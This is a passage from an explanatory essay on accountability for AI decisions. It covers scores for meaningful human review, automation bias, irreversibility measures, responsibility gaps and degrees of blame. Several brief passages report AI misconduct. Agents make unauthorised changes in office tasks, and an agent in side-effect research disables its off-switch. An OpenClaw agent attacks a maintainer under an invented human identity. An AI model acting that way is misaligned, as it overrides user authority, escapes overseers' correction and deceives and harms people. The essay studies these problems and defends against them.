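2. For an observer who knows the recommendation, the only doubt is whether the clerk departed from it. H(Z|Y) = −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98, which is about 0.14.
3. The clerk's score is 0.14 / 1 = 0.14.

If the clerk departs from 20% of recommendations, the same calculation gives 0.72. A clerk who never departs from them scores 0, because the machine's output determines every decision.

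However, nothing in the formula depends on whether the clerk had a good reason to depart. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, half of each kind, and 100 of them are wrong. Four clerks might handle them as follows, with errors and departures spread evenly over both kinds:

| Clerk | Score | Bad recommendations stopped | Good recommendations overturned | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
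| Approves everything | 0 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 |
| Checks carefully | 0.47 | 80 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 40 |
| Overrules 10% at random | 0.47 | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 180 |
| Overrules 20% at random | 0.72 | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 260 |

The careful clerk and the one who overrules 10% at random get the same score, and the clerk who does the most damage gets the highest. A clerk who ignored the system and tossed a coin would score 1, the maximum. The score is defensible as a measure of influence, because the coin-tossing clerk, not the machine, settles the outcome, but it cannot measure review. When recommendations split evenly between the two kinds and the clerk overrules both equally often, the score is just the overrule rate on a different scale, with the same ambiguity.

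The measure can also miss influence. A clerk might judge every file without seeing the system's recommendation. If the clerk and the system are each right 99% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they disagree on about 2% of files, and the clerk scores only 0.14 despite having made every decision alone.

The score also depends on which cases the auditor includes. Many systems approve easy cases and send only proposed refusals to a person. If an auditor scores only those refusals, the recommendation is always "refuse", so learning it removes no uncertainty, and the score is 1 if the reviewer overrules even one case. The lender whose employees confirmed 97 of 100 refusals would then appear to leave the decisions entirely to them. To avoid this, the auditor has to include the applications the system approved.

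Douer and Meyer applied their measure to a model of a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets. The operator in the model knows how reliable the weapon is, has independent information and combines the two rationally. When the weapon was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's score fell below 20%. When they were equally good, the score ranged from about 40% to 80%, and it was higher when both were poor. The score was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or only had the power to stop it, at least when the model left out time pressure.

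This result is a good reason not to treat a human in the loop as proof of human control. It also means a low score is not evidence of negligence, since even an ideal operator should usually defer to a much better machine. A law that required a minimum score would push reviewers to overrule good systems.

### Planted errors

A company can test how well a reviewer catches wrong recommendations by deliberately adding some to the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops. It withdraws any the reviewer misses before they take effect. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, using software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

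An auditor needs to know how often the reviewer overturns good recommendations as well as the share of planted errors caught, because a clerk who rejects everything catches every error. In the table above, the careful clerk overturns 80% of the bad recommendations and about 2% of the good ones, while each random clerk overturns good and bad ones at the same rate. The gap between the two rates shows whether the reviewer can tell good recommendations from bad.

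Tests with planted errors overstate how well reviewers catch real errors if the planted ones are easier to spot. A reviewer who catches a missing signature in a loan file may not notice that the software has confused two people with the same name. Planting errors too often can also inflate the result. If one recommendation in 20 is a planted error while only one in 1,000 is really wrong, reviewers meet errors often enough to stay alert, and they may do worse once the test ends. Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%.

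Experiments can go further by recording what people think before they see the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, describes a strict measure of automation bias that counts only cases in which someone starts with the right answer and then changes it to match wrong advice, which excludes people who would have made the mistake anyway. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, also varies the stated source of the advice. Participants classified aircraft before and after receiving advice that was randomly right or wrong and was attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. Someone who follows bad advice from both has a general habit of deferring, which a rule aimed only at AI would not fix.

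### Evidence on automation bias

Experiments have found different levels of automation bias, and much of the difference seems to come from who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none. These results should be more reassuring for hospitals than for refund departments, where an employee paid to clear a queue may have as little reason to look closely as an online worker does.

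An auditor testing human review needs to know how often reviewers adopt the AI's advice when it is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists' accuracy fell after AI advice in 32 observations, or 0.6% of the total. Only 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting wrong advice. But the paper's percentages are shares of all observations, including the many in which the AI gave no wrong advice. Those 12 harmful adoptions would be 2% of the AI's mistakes if it gave wrong advice in 600 observations, but half of them if it did so in 24.

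*Stuck on Suggestions* reports that research on time pressure is inconclusive and that its effect may depend on the task, so giving reviewers more time may not improve their review. Cigna's 1.2 seconds is too short for anyone to read a file, but a minute isn't necessarily better than 30 seconds. Accurate systems may be especially hard to supervise, because a reviewer who looks closely will nearly always find that the system was right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human judges, found that it is hard to help people oversee an AI system that is usually but not always correct.

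Lawmakers mostly assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight and concluded that people cannot reliably provide it. People who override an algorithm often make the outcome worse. Green argues that these policies give agencies false confidence in bad software and shift the blame for it to frontline staff. He would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

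Some newer evidence suggests that reviewers, particularly experts, do better than Green claims, but his demand for evidence in advance still makes sense. A planted-error test could supply it at modest cost. Governments have been slow to adopt this approach. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as the default safeguard in current American proposals for public-sector AI.

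### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this person protects the system and the organisations behind it. A weak measure of review helps to put people in this position by making approval without scrutiny look like a decision.

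Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. The doctors made the final decision and answered for it, which gave them a real chance to check the AI. The five finance workers, mostly bankers, could not approve or refuse loans themselves. Software did that, and the bankers had to explain the results to customers. One said customers were "not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me".

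Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record", someone who has to justify a decision they did not make. The bankers often could not see why the software had refused a loan. One banker had two customers in very similar situations, but the software approved one and refused the other. Others knew of applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a medical emergency or natural disaster, but the software gave them little opportunity to add that context. A reviewer in this position would fail every test of meaningful involvement but would still seem responsible to the customer.

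Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and the bankers described having to explain refusals but did not mention losing their jobs over them. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a larger, multi-year field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, which also found that employers expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made. Where workers could not keep learning from the people they dealt with, having to explain the AI's answers tended to become pressure to accept them. Requiring workers to explain AI decisions may therefore weaken their review of those decisions, which is supposed to justify the requirement.

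Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on workers whom customers never meet: data annotators, content moderators and junior operators. They argue that these workers may also be exposed to liability for failures they could not prevent.

Elish's idea does not excuse every reviewer. One Cigna doctor denied about 121,000 claims in two months, and no doctor could have believed they were examining each patient's case at that rate. Someone who signs a statement that they reviewed a file is responsible for that statement, even if they are not mainly responsible for the policy that made a proper review impossible. The bankers only delivered the news and did not say they had reviewed a file.

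Naming somebody is also useful, because otherwise everyone involved can blame the others. SmarterArticles reports that a September 2026 article by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group advised companies to "name a human accountable for every decision", since courts, regulators and boards need someone to hold responsible. The article said that responsibility should also reach developers and the companies that deploy their systems. SmarterArticles warns that companies may follow the first recommendation and forget the second, because putting a name on a form is much easier.

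This danger is smaller if the company names someone who controls the conditions of review. At Cigna that would be an executive who could change the PxDx list or hire more doctors, and at the retailer it would be a manager who could cap the agent's refunds. Before accepting a name, a regulator could ask whether that person can slow the flow of cases, see the evidence behind a recommendation and switch the system off. A banker who can do none of these may still have to explain a refusal to a customer, but the bank should name someone else on the form.

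## Irreversibility as a measure

A careless review does less damage if someone can correct the mistake later. If the retailer wrongly refuses a refund, an employee can still pay it a week later. But if nobody can undo an action, a later review can only explain the harm or lead to compensation, so the last human check before the action matters most.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its goal badly. They can correct the goal immediately, but the equipment stays broken. It can suddenly become too late to prevent this kind of harm. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that language-model agents made in simulated tasks. Where the researchers could establish exactly when an error became impossible to correct, it was at the erroneous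 action itself.

### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People call an action irreversible when it is physically impossible to undo, when undoing it is costly, or when they can undo it only for a limited time. The same event can fit more than one of these meanings:

| Event | Is undoing it possible? | Cost | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent email | Not once someone has read it | A correction or apology | A few seconds, if the email service delays sending |
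| Deleted database with a backup | Mostly | Staff time and any data added since the backup | Until the backup expires |
| Refused loan, later granted | Yes for the refusal, but perhaps not for its effects | Little for the lender, possibly a lot for the applicant | Until the applicant loses the house they wanted to buy |
| Military strike | Not if it kills someone | Rebuilding, if it only destroys property | Until impact, if an operator can call it off |

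*Revisable by Design* (2026) mixes two of these meanings. It counts an agent's action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would be prohibitively expensive, which puts a costly repair in the same class as a death. *POLAR* (2026), a method for blocking risky tool calls, separates them. It gives a full score to an action with an exact inverse and a lower score, depending on the loss, to one that can only be compensated for. An action that is reversible within some limit gets a full score while the limit holds and zero afterwards.

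The database is less recoverable than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
- the person or system responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A backup meets only the first condition, and restoring it can destroy other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed an agent's edit but also erased what someone else had written afterwards. Merging the versions kept the later work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but did not resolve overlapping edits.

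The loan is the hardest case because whether the refusal can be reversed depends on whether we consider the lender or the applicant. The lender can reverse it by changing one field in a database, but if the applicant has already lost the house, the new loan won't bring it back.

### Measures from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to measure irreversibility so that they can subtract a penalty from a program's reward when it causes unnecessary damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many states of the world an action puts out of reach:

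d = (1/N) × Σ max(R₀(s) − R₁(s), 0)

Here N is the number of possible states, R₀(s) is how easily the agent could reach state s if it did nothing, and R₁(s) is how easily it can reach s after acting. In the simplest version, R is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for one it can't, so d is the share of all states that the action puts out of reach.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each whole or broken, which makes eight possible arrangements. If the agent breaks one vase, it can reach only the four arrangements in which that vase is broken, so d = 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks all three, only one arrangement is left, so d = 7/8 = 0.875. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the original state, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would incur no further penalty for breaking the others.

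Relative reachability improves on this, but less than it might seem. In a room with 100 vases, breaking ten gives a score of 0.999, and breaking the other 90 adds less than 0.001.

Krakovna and colleagues also use a version in which R decreases as the number of steps needed to reach a state increases. This version adds a small penalty for changes that the agent can reverse only slowly.

How irreversible an action appears depends on what the researcher compares it with. An agent penalised for any departure from the starting state may try to stop other people's irreversible actions. In one test, it could take a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt to prevent a customer from eating it. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that step. They also include delayed effects, because a vase placed on a conveyor belt doesn't break until it falls off the end.

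Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of goals other than the agent's own instead of a set of states. It estimates how well the agent could achieve each goal after acting and after doing nothing, then adds up the sizes of the differences. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

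In small grid-based simulations, the method prevented several kinds of side effect even with randomly chosen goals, and five goals were enough. But the simplest version failed the off-switch test because it looked only one step ahead, and the benefit of disabling the switch came later.

Neither measure accounts for whose losses matter. Relative reachability gives no more weight to a state in which the loan applicant gets the house than to one in which a box is in a different corner. That may be acceptable for training a robot, but a court or regulator cares about the applicant.

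### Applying the idea to language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that these measures work only in fairly simple environments, because advanced agents operate in settings that nobody can fully observe. Researchers have since adapted the idea. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the comparison with a cautious default action but replaces the set of goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) bounds the chance that an agent triggers an irreversible action before its task ends.

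Someone still has to determine which actions are irreversible, and this is hard even in a simulation. Dokme and colleagues demonstrated a fix for 57 of their 129 errors and proved that 15 had none. They could not determine whether the other 57 could be fixed. Even a known fix may not help if the agent has to apply it. Of the 57 errors with a known fix, 12 were never corrected by any of the 12 models tested, even with repair instructions.

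Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read data to R4, which includes tools that send messages to outsiders. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were stricter. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. This suggests that assessors need much more precise instructions, although the review did not test agreement between independent reviewers.

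Measures of irreversibility also need a sensible default for unfamiliar tools. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) pairs tools with actions that compensate for their effects, and treats a tool without a matching action as having no side effects. This seems backwards, since a payment tool with no refund function would be treated as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi put unknown tools in R4 unless a trusted description supports a lower class.

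An agent's work is easiest to undo when the agent has changed only local files. *Cordon* (2026) reports a median rollback time of 4.17 milliseconds for such changes. *UndoBench* (2026) left checkpoint-and-restore out of its main comparison partly because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote cloud or payment service. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer covered reversing outside effects such as payments.

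### The cost and time of restoring someone's position

A more useful measure for assigning responsibility is the cost and time needed to put the affected person back where they would otherwise have been. An assessor would identify that person, find the cheapest remedy, and record its cost, how long it takes and when it stops being available. The assessor would list separately any loss the remedy can't repair.

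Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly closes the account of a seller who earns £240 a day through the site, spread evenly over 24 hours. An employee paid £30 an hour needs two hours to reopen the account. The retailer deletes a closed account's customer reviews after 30 days. Without them, the seller would earn half as much for 60 days while collecting new ones.

| When the retailer notices | Staff cost | Lost earnings | Total cost | Time until the position is restored |
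|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 hour | £60 | £30 | £90 | 3 hours |
| After 5 days | £60 | £1,220 | £1,280 | About 5 days |
| After 35 days | £60 | £15,620 | £15,680 | About 95 days |

The agent did the same thing in each case, and the software can always reopen the account. But the cost to the seller depends mostly on how soon somebody notices, and reopening the account doesn't restore the seller's position unless the retailer also pays for the lost earnings.

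The retailer can use these figures to decide whether to require approval before closing an account. If it closes 1,000 accounts a month and 1% of the closures are wrong, it makes ten mistakes. Checking every closure at £5 each would cost £5,000. If the retailer normally notices a mistake within an hour, the ten mistakes cost £900 and the checks aren't worth it on cost alone. If it takes five days, they cost £12,800, and even a reviewer who caught half of them would save £6,400, which is more than the checks cost.

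Two auditors could use company records to agree on the staff time and the 30-day limit, but they might disagree about the seller's future earnings. Some losses also cannot be reversed at any cost. The Florida jury in the Tesla case awarded compensation to Naibel Benavides Leon's parents, but the money could not bring back their daughter. An assessor should record a death as irreversible rather than assign it a very high restoration cost.

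### High stakes without a choice

Irreversibility measures part of what is at stake in an action, not whether a system chose it. For example, a missile's contact fuse sets off the warhead on impact. Nobody can reverse the explosion, but the fuse only executes a rule its designers chose.

Recruitment software that ranks 200 applicants can make a decision even though the employer can rerun the ranking in seconds. If the employer did not specify the criteria and invites only the top ten, the software has selected who gets an interview. Defining decisions by irreversibility would therefore exclude this ranking, even though it would count a fuse blowing as a decision.

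Article 7 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider autonomy and reversibility separately when it assesses whether to add a use to the high-risk list. The Commission must look at both how autonomously the system acts and how easily people can reverse its outcomes. However, the article mixes reversibility with severity, because harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, even if someone could correct it quickly.

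Whether an action can be reversed is also separate from whether the user permitted it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on office tasks and compared every change they made with what the user had authorised. In 15.2% of runs, the model made an unauthorised change, and in 7.6% the change was visible outside the workspace. An agent that moves the wrong meeting has exceeded its authority even if the user can move it back. Sending an email that the user asked for is within the agent's authority, although the email cannot be unsent.

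### Small steps with a permanent result

Judging actions one at a time can hide permanent harm. Suppose an agent saves storage by deleting one of a database's 30 identical backups each day. After each of the first 29 deletions, someone could still recreate the missing copies from those that remain. Once the agent deletes the last copy, the database has no backup.

Krakovna and colleagues' measure would put nearly all the penalty on the thirtieth deletion. But a person who approved only that deletion may have believed other copies existed, and whoever told the agent to keep deleting backups without setting a minimum number to keep may deserve more of the blame. A log that classifies each tool call separately, as Anthropic did in its study, would not show this.

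*Revisable by Design* gives a whole task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1. The ratio depends on the task's tools and is fixed before work starts, so it can't reflect how many backups are left. Waghmare and Sufi's software does track some sequences of actions. After an agent has read data, the software reclassifies as R4 any later call that could send data out, unless the call's destination is on an approved list.

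Applied to records of earlier agent runs, this rule would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks that could be traced to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only between reading and writing. All 11 extra cases depended on treating visits to web pages as a way to leak data. A company could write a similar rule for backups, requiring approval for any action that would leave fewer than three copies.

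### A trigger for human review

Irreversibility is best used to determine when a person must review an action before it happens. Canada's federal government already uses it this way. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has four impact levels, from effects that are "reversible and brief" to ones that are "irreversible and perpetual". At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

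The scoring weakens this rule. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, questions about impact, including reversibility, account for at most 52 of 169 points. A system with the maximum impact score and no other points would get 31%, which puts it in the second level, where software may decide alone. Real systems would score points on other questions too, but a permanent effect on someone should be enough by itself to require review.

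Irreversibility is less useful for allocating blame. It is a reason to expect more care from whoever gave an agent the power to do permanent damage, but it doesn't show whether the manager or the engineer granted that power. Researchers can use it to compare agents if they apply the same list of irreversible actions to each one. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% of tool calls, for example, would change with a different list.

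Even as a trigger for approval, irreversibility needs a fairly high threshold. Waghmare and Sufi's rule required approval for everything outside the two most reversible classes, which produced 1,904 requests in 1,209 harmless runs. If a company sends its employees that many requests, they may approve actions as quickly as Cigna's doctors signed denials.

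## Whether responsibility follows the decision

Many people assume that whoever makes a decision should answer for it. Brown and Yamoah (2026) write in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, that "accountability usually follows the decision-maker". In *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI*, Burke (2026) quotes a 1979 IBM training manual's argument that a computer must never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable.

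Companies now let software make such decisions anyway. If responsibility follows the decision, some of the resulting harms fall into a responsibility gap, in which no person seems to meet the conditions for being fairly held responsible.

### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, which is about machines that learn. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about weapons. Put together, it runs like this:

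1. People are responsible for an act only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Nobody has that knowledge and control over a particular act of a learning system.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning systems do.

For ordinary machines, Matthias thinks the operating manual determines who has control. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who then switches the machine on accepts responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

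A machine that learns can change its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each type of terrain was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator did not tell it to, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars.

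Sparrow imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that nobody can fairly be held responsible, because the designers built the weapon to make its own choices, the commander could not have predicted this one, and a machine cannot be punished. Sparrow thinks someone must be responsible for killing in war, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong. Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so he wants society to deal with the gap in responsibility.

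### Responsibility for deploying the system

The second premise is plausible for a single act but much less plausible for a system's general behaviour. Matthias gives the example of software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. He notes that requiring an expert to check every result would defeat the software's purpose. Brown and Yamoah describe a real equivalent in Tanzania, where software can classify chest X-rays for tuberculosis without a trained reader on site.

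Suppose such software misses 10% of cases, and a health programme screens 1,000 people who have the disease. The programme's managers can expect it to miss about 100 of them, though nobody can predict which ones. The managers accepted that number when they chose the software and its settings. They also chose what to tell patients. According to Brown and Yamoah, patients do not learn that an AI system read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human check.

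Matthias partly accepts this. He also gives the example of a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point". Much of the disagreement is about whether it is a different point. If the aim is to compensate the executive or prevent a repeat, responsibility for selling the lift is usually enough.

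Making a decision may not be enough to deserve blame. If the health programme tested its software properly and the alternative was no screening at all, its managers did nothing wrong, yet about 100 people went undiagnosed. People already accept that some harms are nobody's fault. Matthias himself says that if a technician loses a remotely controlled rover in a Martian sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost.

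A responsibility gap is troubling only if blame seems appropriate but nobody deserves it. Sparrow's bombing example fits this better than the lift example, because a soldier who did the same thing would face trial. But if the weapon could not recognise surrender, a test would probably have revealed this, and whoever skipped the test is to blame. Sparrow's argument is strongest when the weapon passed thorough tests and then failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, which covers far fewer cases than everything a learning system does.

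Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, challenge the first premise. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the robots do. This could work for accountability, but it works less well for blame, because volunteering to take the blame for an unforeseeable massacre does not make a general guilty of wrongdoing. If the person who signs is junior, the arrangement creates a moral crumple zone, in which someone with little control over a system is blamed for its failures.

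### Whether a machine could be responsible

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the third premise, that punishing a machine is impossible or pointless. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, proposes five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense.

A company cannot feel remorse either, but a court can fine it because it has money. The refund agent has none. If a court fined it, the retailer would have to pay, so the court might as well fine the retailer directly. (The UN's draft on autonomous weapons rules out transferring responsibility to machines at all.)

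*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's position is incoherent because it describes a weapon that makes its own decisions but is not responsible for them. It holds that either the weapon is an agent and is responsible, or it only carries out choices that people built into it and those people are responsible. This would follow if deciding required the understanding that makes someone fair to blame. But a four-year-old can choose to push another child without being fully responsible for it. If deciding only means selecting one of the available courses of action, a machine can make a decision without being responsible for it.

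### Whether there is one gap, several or none

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for an explanation, judging someone's character by what they did, and imposing a sanction. If one of these does not fit a case, another may. For example, the health programme's managers might not deserve blame for a missed diagnosis, but a patient can still demand an explanation from them.

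Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci also think that responsibility takes several forms, but conclude in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that each can have its own gap:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot understand or explain what they and the system did.
- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from officials.
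- **Active responsibility:** the people who build and run the system are not aware, motivated or able enough to meet their duty to prevent harm.

Distinguishing between kinds of responsibility gap is more useful than asking whether a single gap exists, because they have different remedies. In the screening programme, having no one to blame may be acceptable, but leaving patients without an explanation is not. The programme could fix that fairly easily by telling patients about the software and its error rate.

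Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements must change before accountability is possible. They discuss an agent built with OpenClaw that attacked the maintainer of an open-source project for rejecting its proposed code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. Somebody presumably set it up, so there may be no gap in Matthias's sense, but the maintainer had nobody to hold to account. Requiring agents to carry the name of a traceable operator would help more here than a better theory of blame. Matthias now also stresses practical obstacles. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

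### Command responsibility and directives fixed in advance

Armies already hold people responsible for acts they did not choose. Under international criminal law, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues against Sparrow that the chain of command can distribute responsibility for autonomous weapons too. Command responsibility does not transfer directly, though, because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one.

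In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems to give commanders the necessary foresight. It resembles an advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first study a system in trials and simulations, slowing down a fast system, such as a cyber defence, and speeding up a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol, so that they could follow its choices at human speed. They would then record in the directive what the system may do.

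In the drone swarm example, a directive could specify whether the drones may search for the missing tanks after the target formation scatters. The commander could then no longer say that the question never came up. A directive that forbids searching leaves the swarm no discretion on that point. If it permits searching, the commander has knowingly left the choice of tank to the swarm and has to justify that.

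A familiar weakness of advance directives in medicine is that patients may fall ill in ways they never considered. Devitt likewise leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough. A directive could require the swarm to return whenever it meets something unexpected, but the swarm would have to detect it as unexpected.

### Whether talk of machine decisions launders blame

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72% of the 29 who responded agreed, including 17% who agreed strongly. Another 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral.

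Simon Chesterman, a panellist from the National University of Singapore, warned that saying agents "decide" makes it easier for companies and governments to "launder responsibility". Amit Shah, who runs Instalily.ai, called the autonomous decision maker "a governance fiction". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed that governance must fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought treating them this way was unsuitable for high-stakes decisions but might be fine elsewhere.

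The vote is hard to interpret because the statement combines two ideas. Treating an agent as a decision maker could mean recording that it selected the action, or holding it responsible for the result. Most of the quoted objections are to the second idea. Executives may also confuse the two. BCG reports that in an earlier survey by the same organisations, 69% of respondents thought companies would have to manage differently to hold AI agents accountable for their decisions and actions.

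Refusing to say that machines decide can also hide responsibility. If the retailer records every refund as the manager's decision, an investigator will look for the moment when the manager chose to pay this customer and won't find one. If it records that the agent chose, the investigator can ask who gave the agent that discretion and why the payment system did not check the refund window. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information, and Cigna denies that PxDx is an algorithm. Both descriptions draw attention away from the choices people made when they designed the scoring method or wrote the list.

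Waltermann, in a paper on the legal responsibility of AI, argues that the risk of people hiding behind an AI system is no reason for the law never to hold the system responsible. People could hide behind it only if its responsibility reduced theirs, and the law can prevent that. Convicting a getaway driver, for example, does not acquit the robber. So a company can call its agent the decision maker and still be responsible for everything the agent does.

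Chesterman (2026) writes in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can deal with many of the mistakes AI agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control.

### Degree of responsibility

When several people and a system all contribute to an outcome, it would help to measure how much each contributed. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to do this in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A contributor's degree of responsibility is

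1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this contributor becomes decisive, meaning that a change in their choice alone would change the outcome. If nothing could make them decisive for the actual outcome, they score 0.

In an 11–0 vote, one voter switching sides would not change the result. If five of the others switched first, the vote would be 6–5, and this voter would become decisive. So k is 5, and each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six majority voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and each scores 1.

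These scores add up to about 1.8 in the first vote and 6 in the second, rather than 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages the way the Florida jury did between George McGee and Tesla. But they fit the idea that one person's responsibility need not reduce another's.

Now suppose that the refund agent proposes a refund, and an employee and a manager both approve it. Their scores depend on the company's rule:

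| Rule for paying | Agent | Employee | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two are enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any one is enough | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The agent proposes, and the refund is paid unless both people object | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under the last rule, the agent could have prevented the payment by not proposing it. The employee could have prevented it only if the manager had also objected, so one other change is needed and the employee scores 1/2. Without the manager, the employee's objection would have been enough, for a score of 1. Adding a second reviewer therefore lowers the first reviewer's score under this rule, but not under the first rule, where each reviewer has a veto. A company that wants its reviewers to remain fully answerable should give each of them a veto.

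An employee who can veto refunds but approves them all without reading the files scores 1 under Chockler and Halpern's rule, the same as a careful colleague who approved this refund. Douer and Meyer's entropy measure gives the first employee 0. The scores differ because the entropy measure depends on how often a person overrules the machine, while Chockler and Halpern's rule depends on whether overruling it this time would have changed the outcome. Chockler and Halpern's rule is more relevant to accountability, since someone who could have stopped a payment can reasonably be asked why they did not.

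Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they could expect to bear, given what they knew. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An assessor can also base blame on what a person should have known, so that ignorance caused by careless testing is no excuse.

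Suppose the manager can veto refunds and knows that 1% of those proposed break the rules. The manager's degree of blame for approving one refund without reading it is 0.01. If the manager approves a batch of 100 this way, the chance that at least one breaks the rules is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the degree of blame for letting through at least one bad refund is about 0.63. Anyone assessing reviewers who sign in bulk, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, should therefore consider the whole batch rather than each approval separately.

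The scores also depend on whom the assessor includes. The table leaves out the executive who approved the agent and the engineer who connected it to the payment system without a check. If either of them, acting alone, could have prevented the refund, that person also scores 1. The formula doesn't determine whom to include, so someone has to investigate that separately.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

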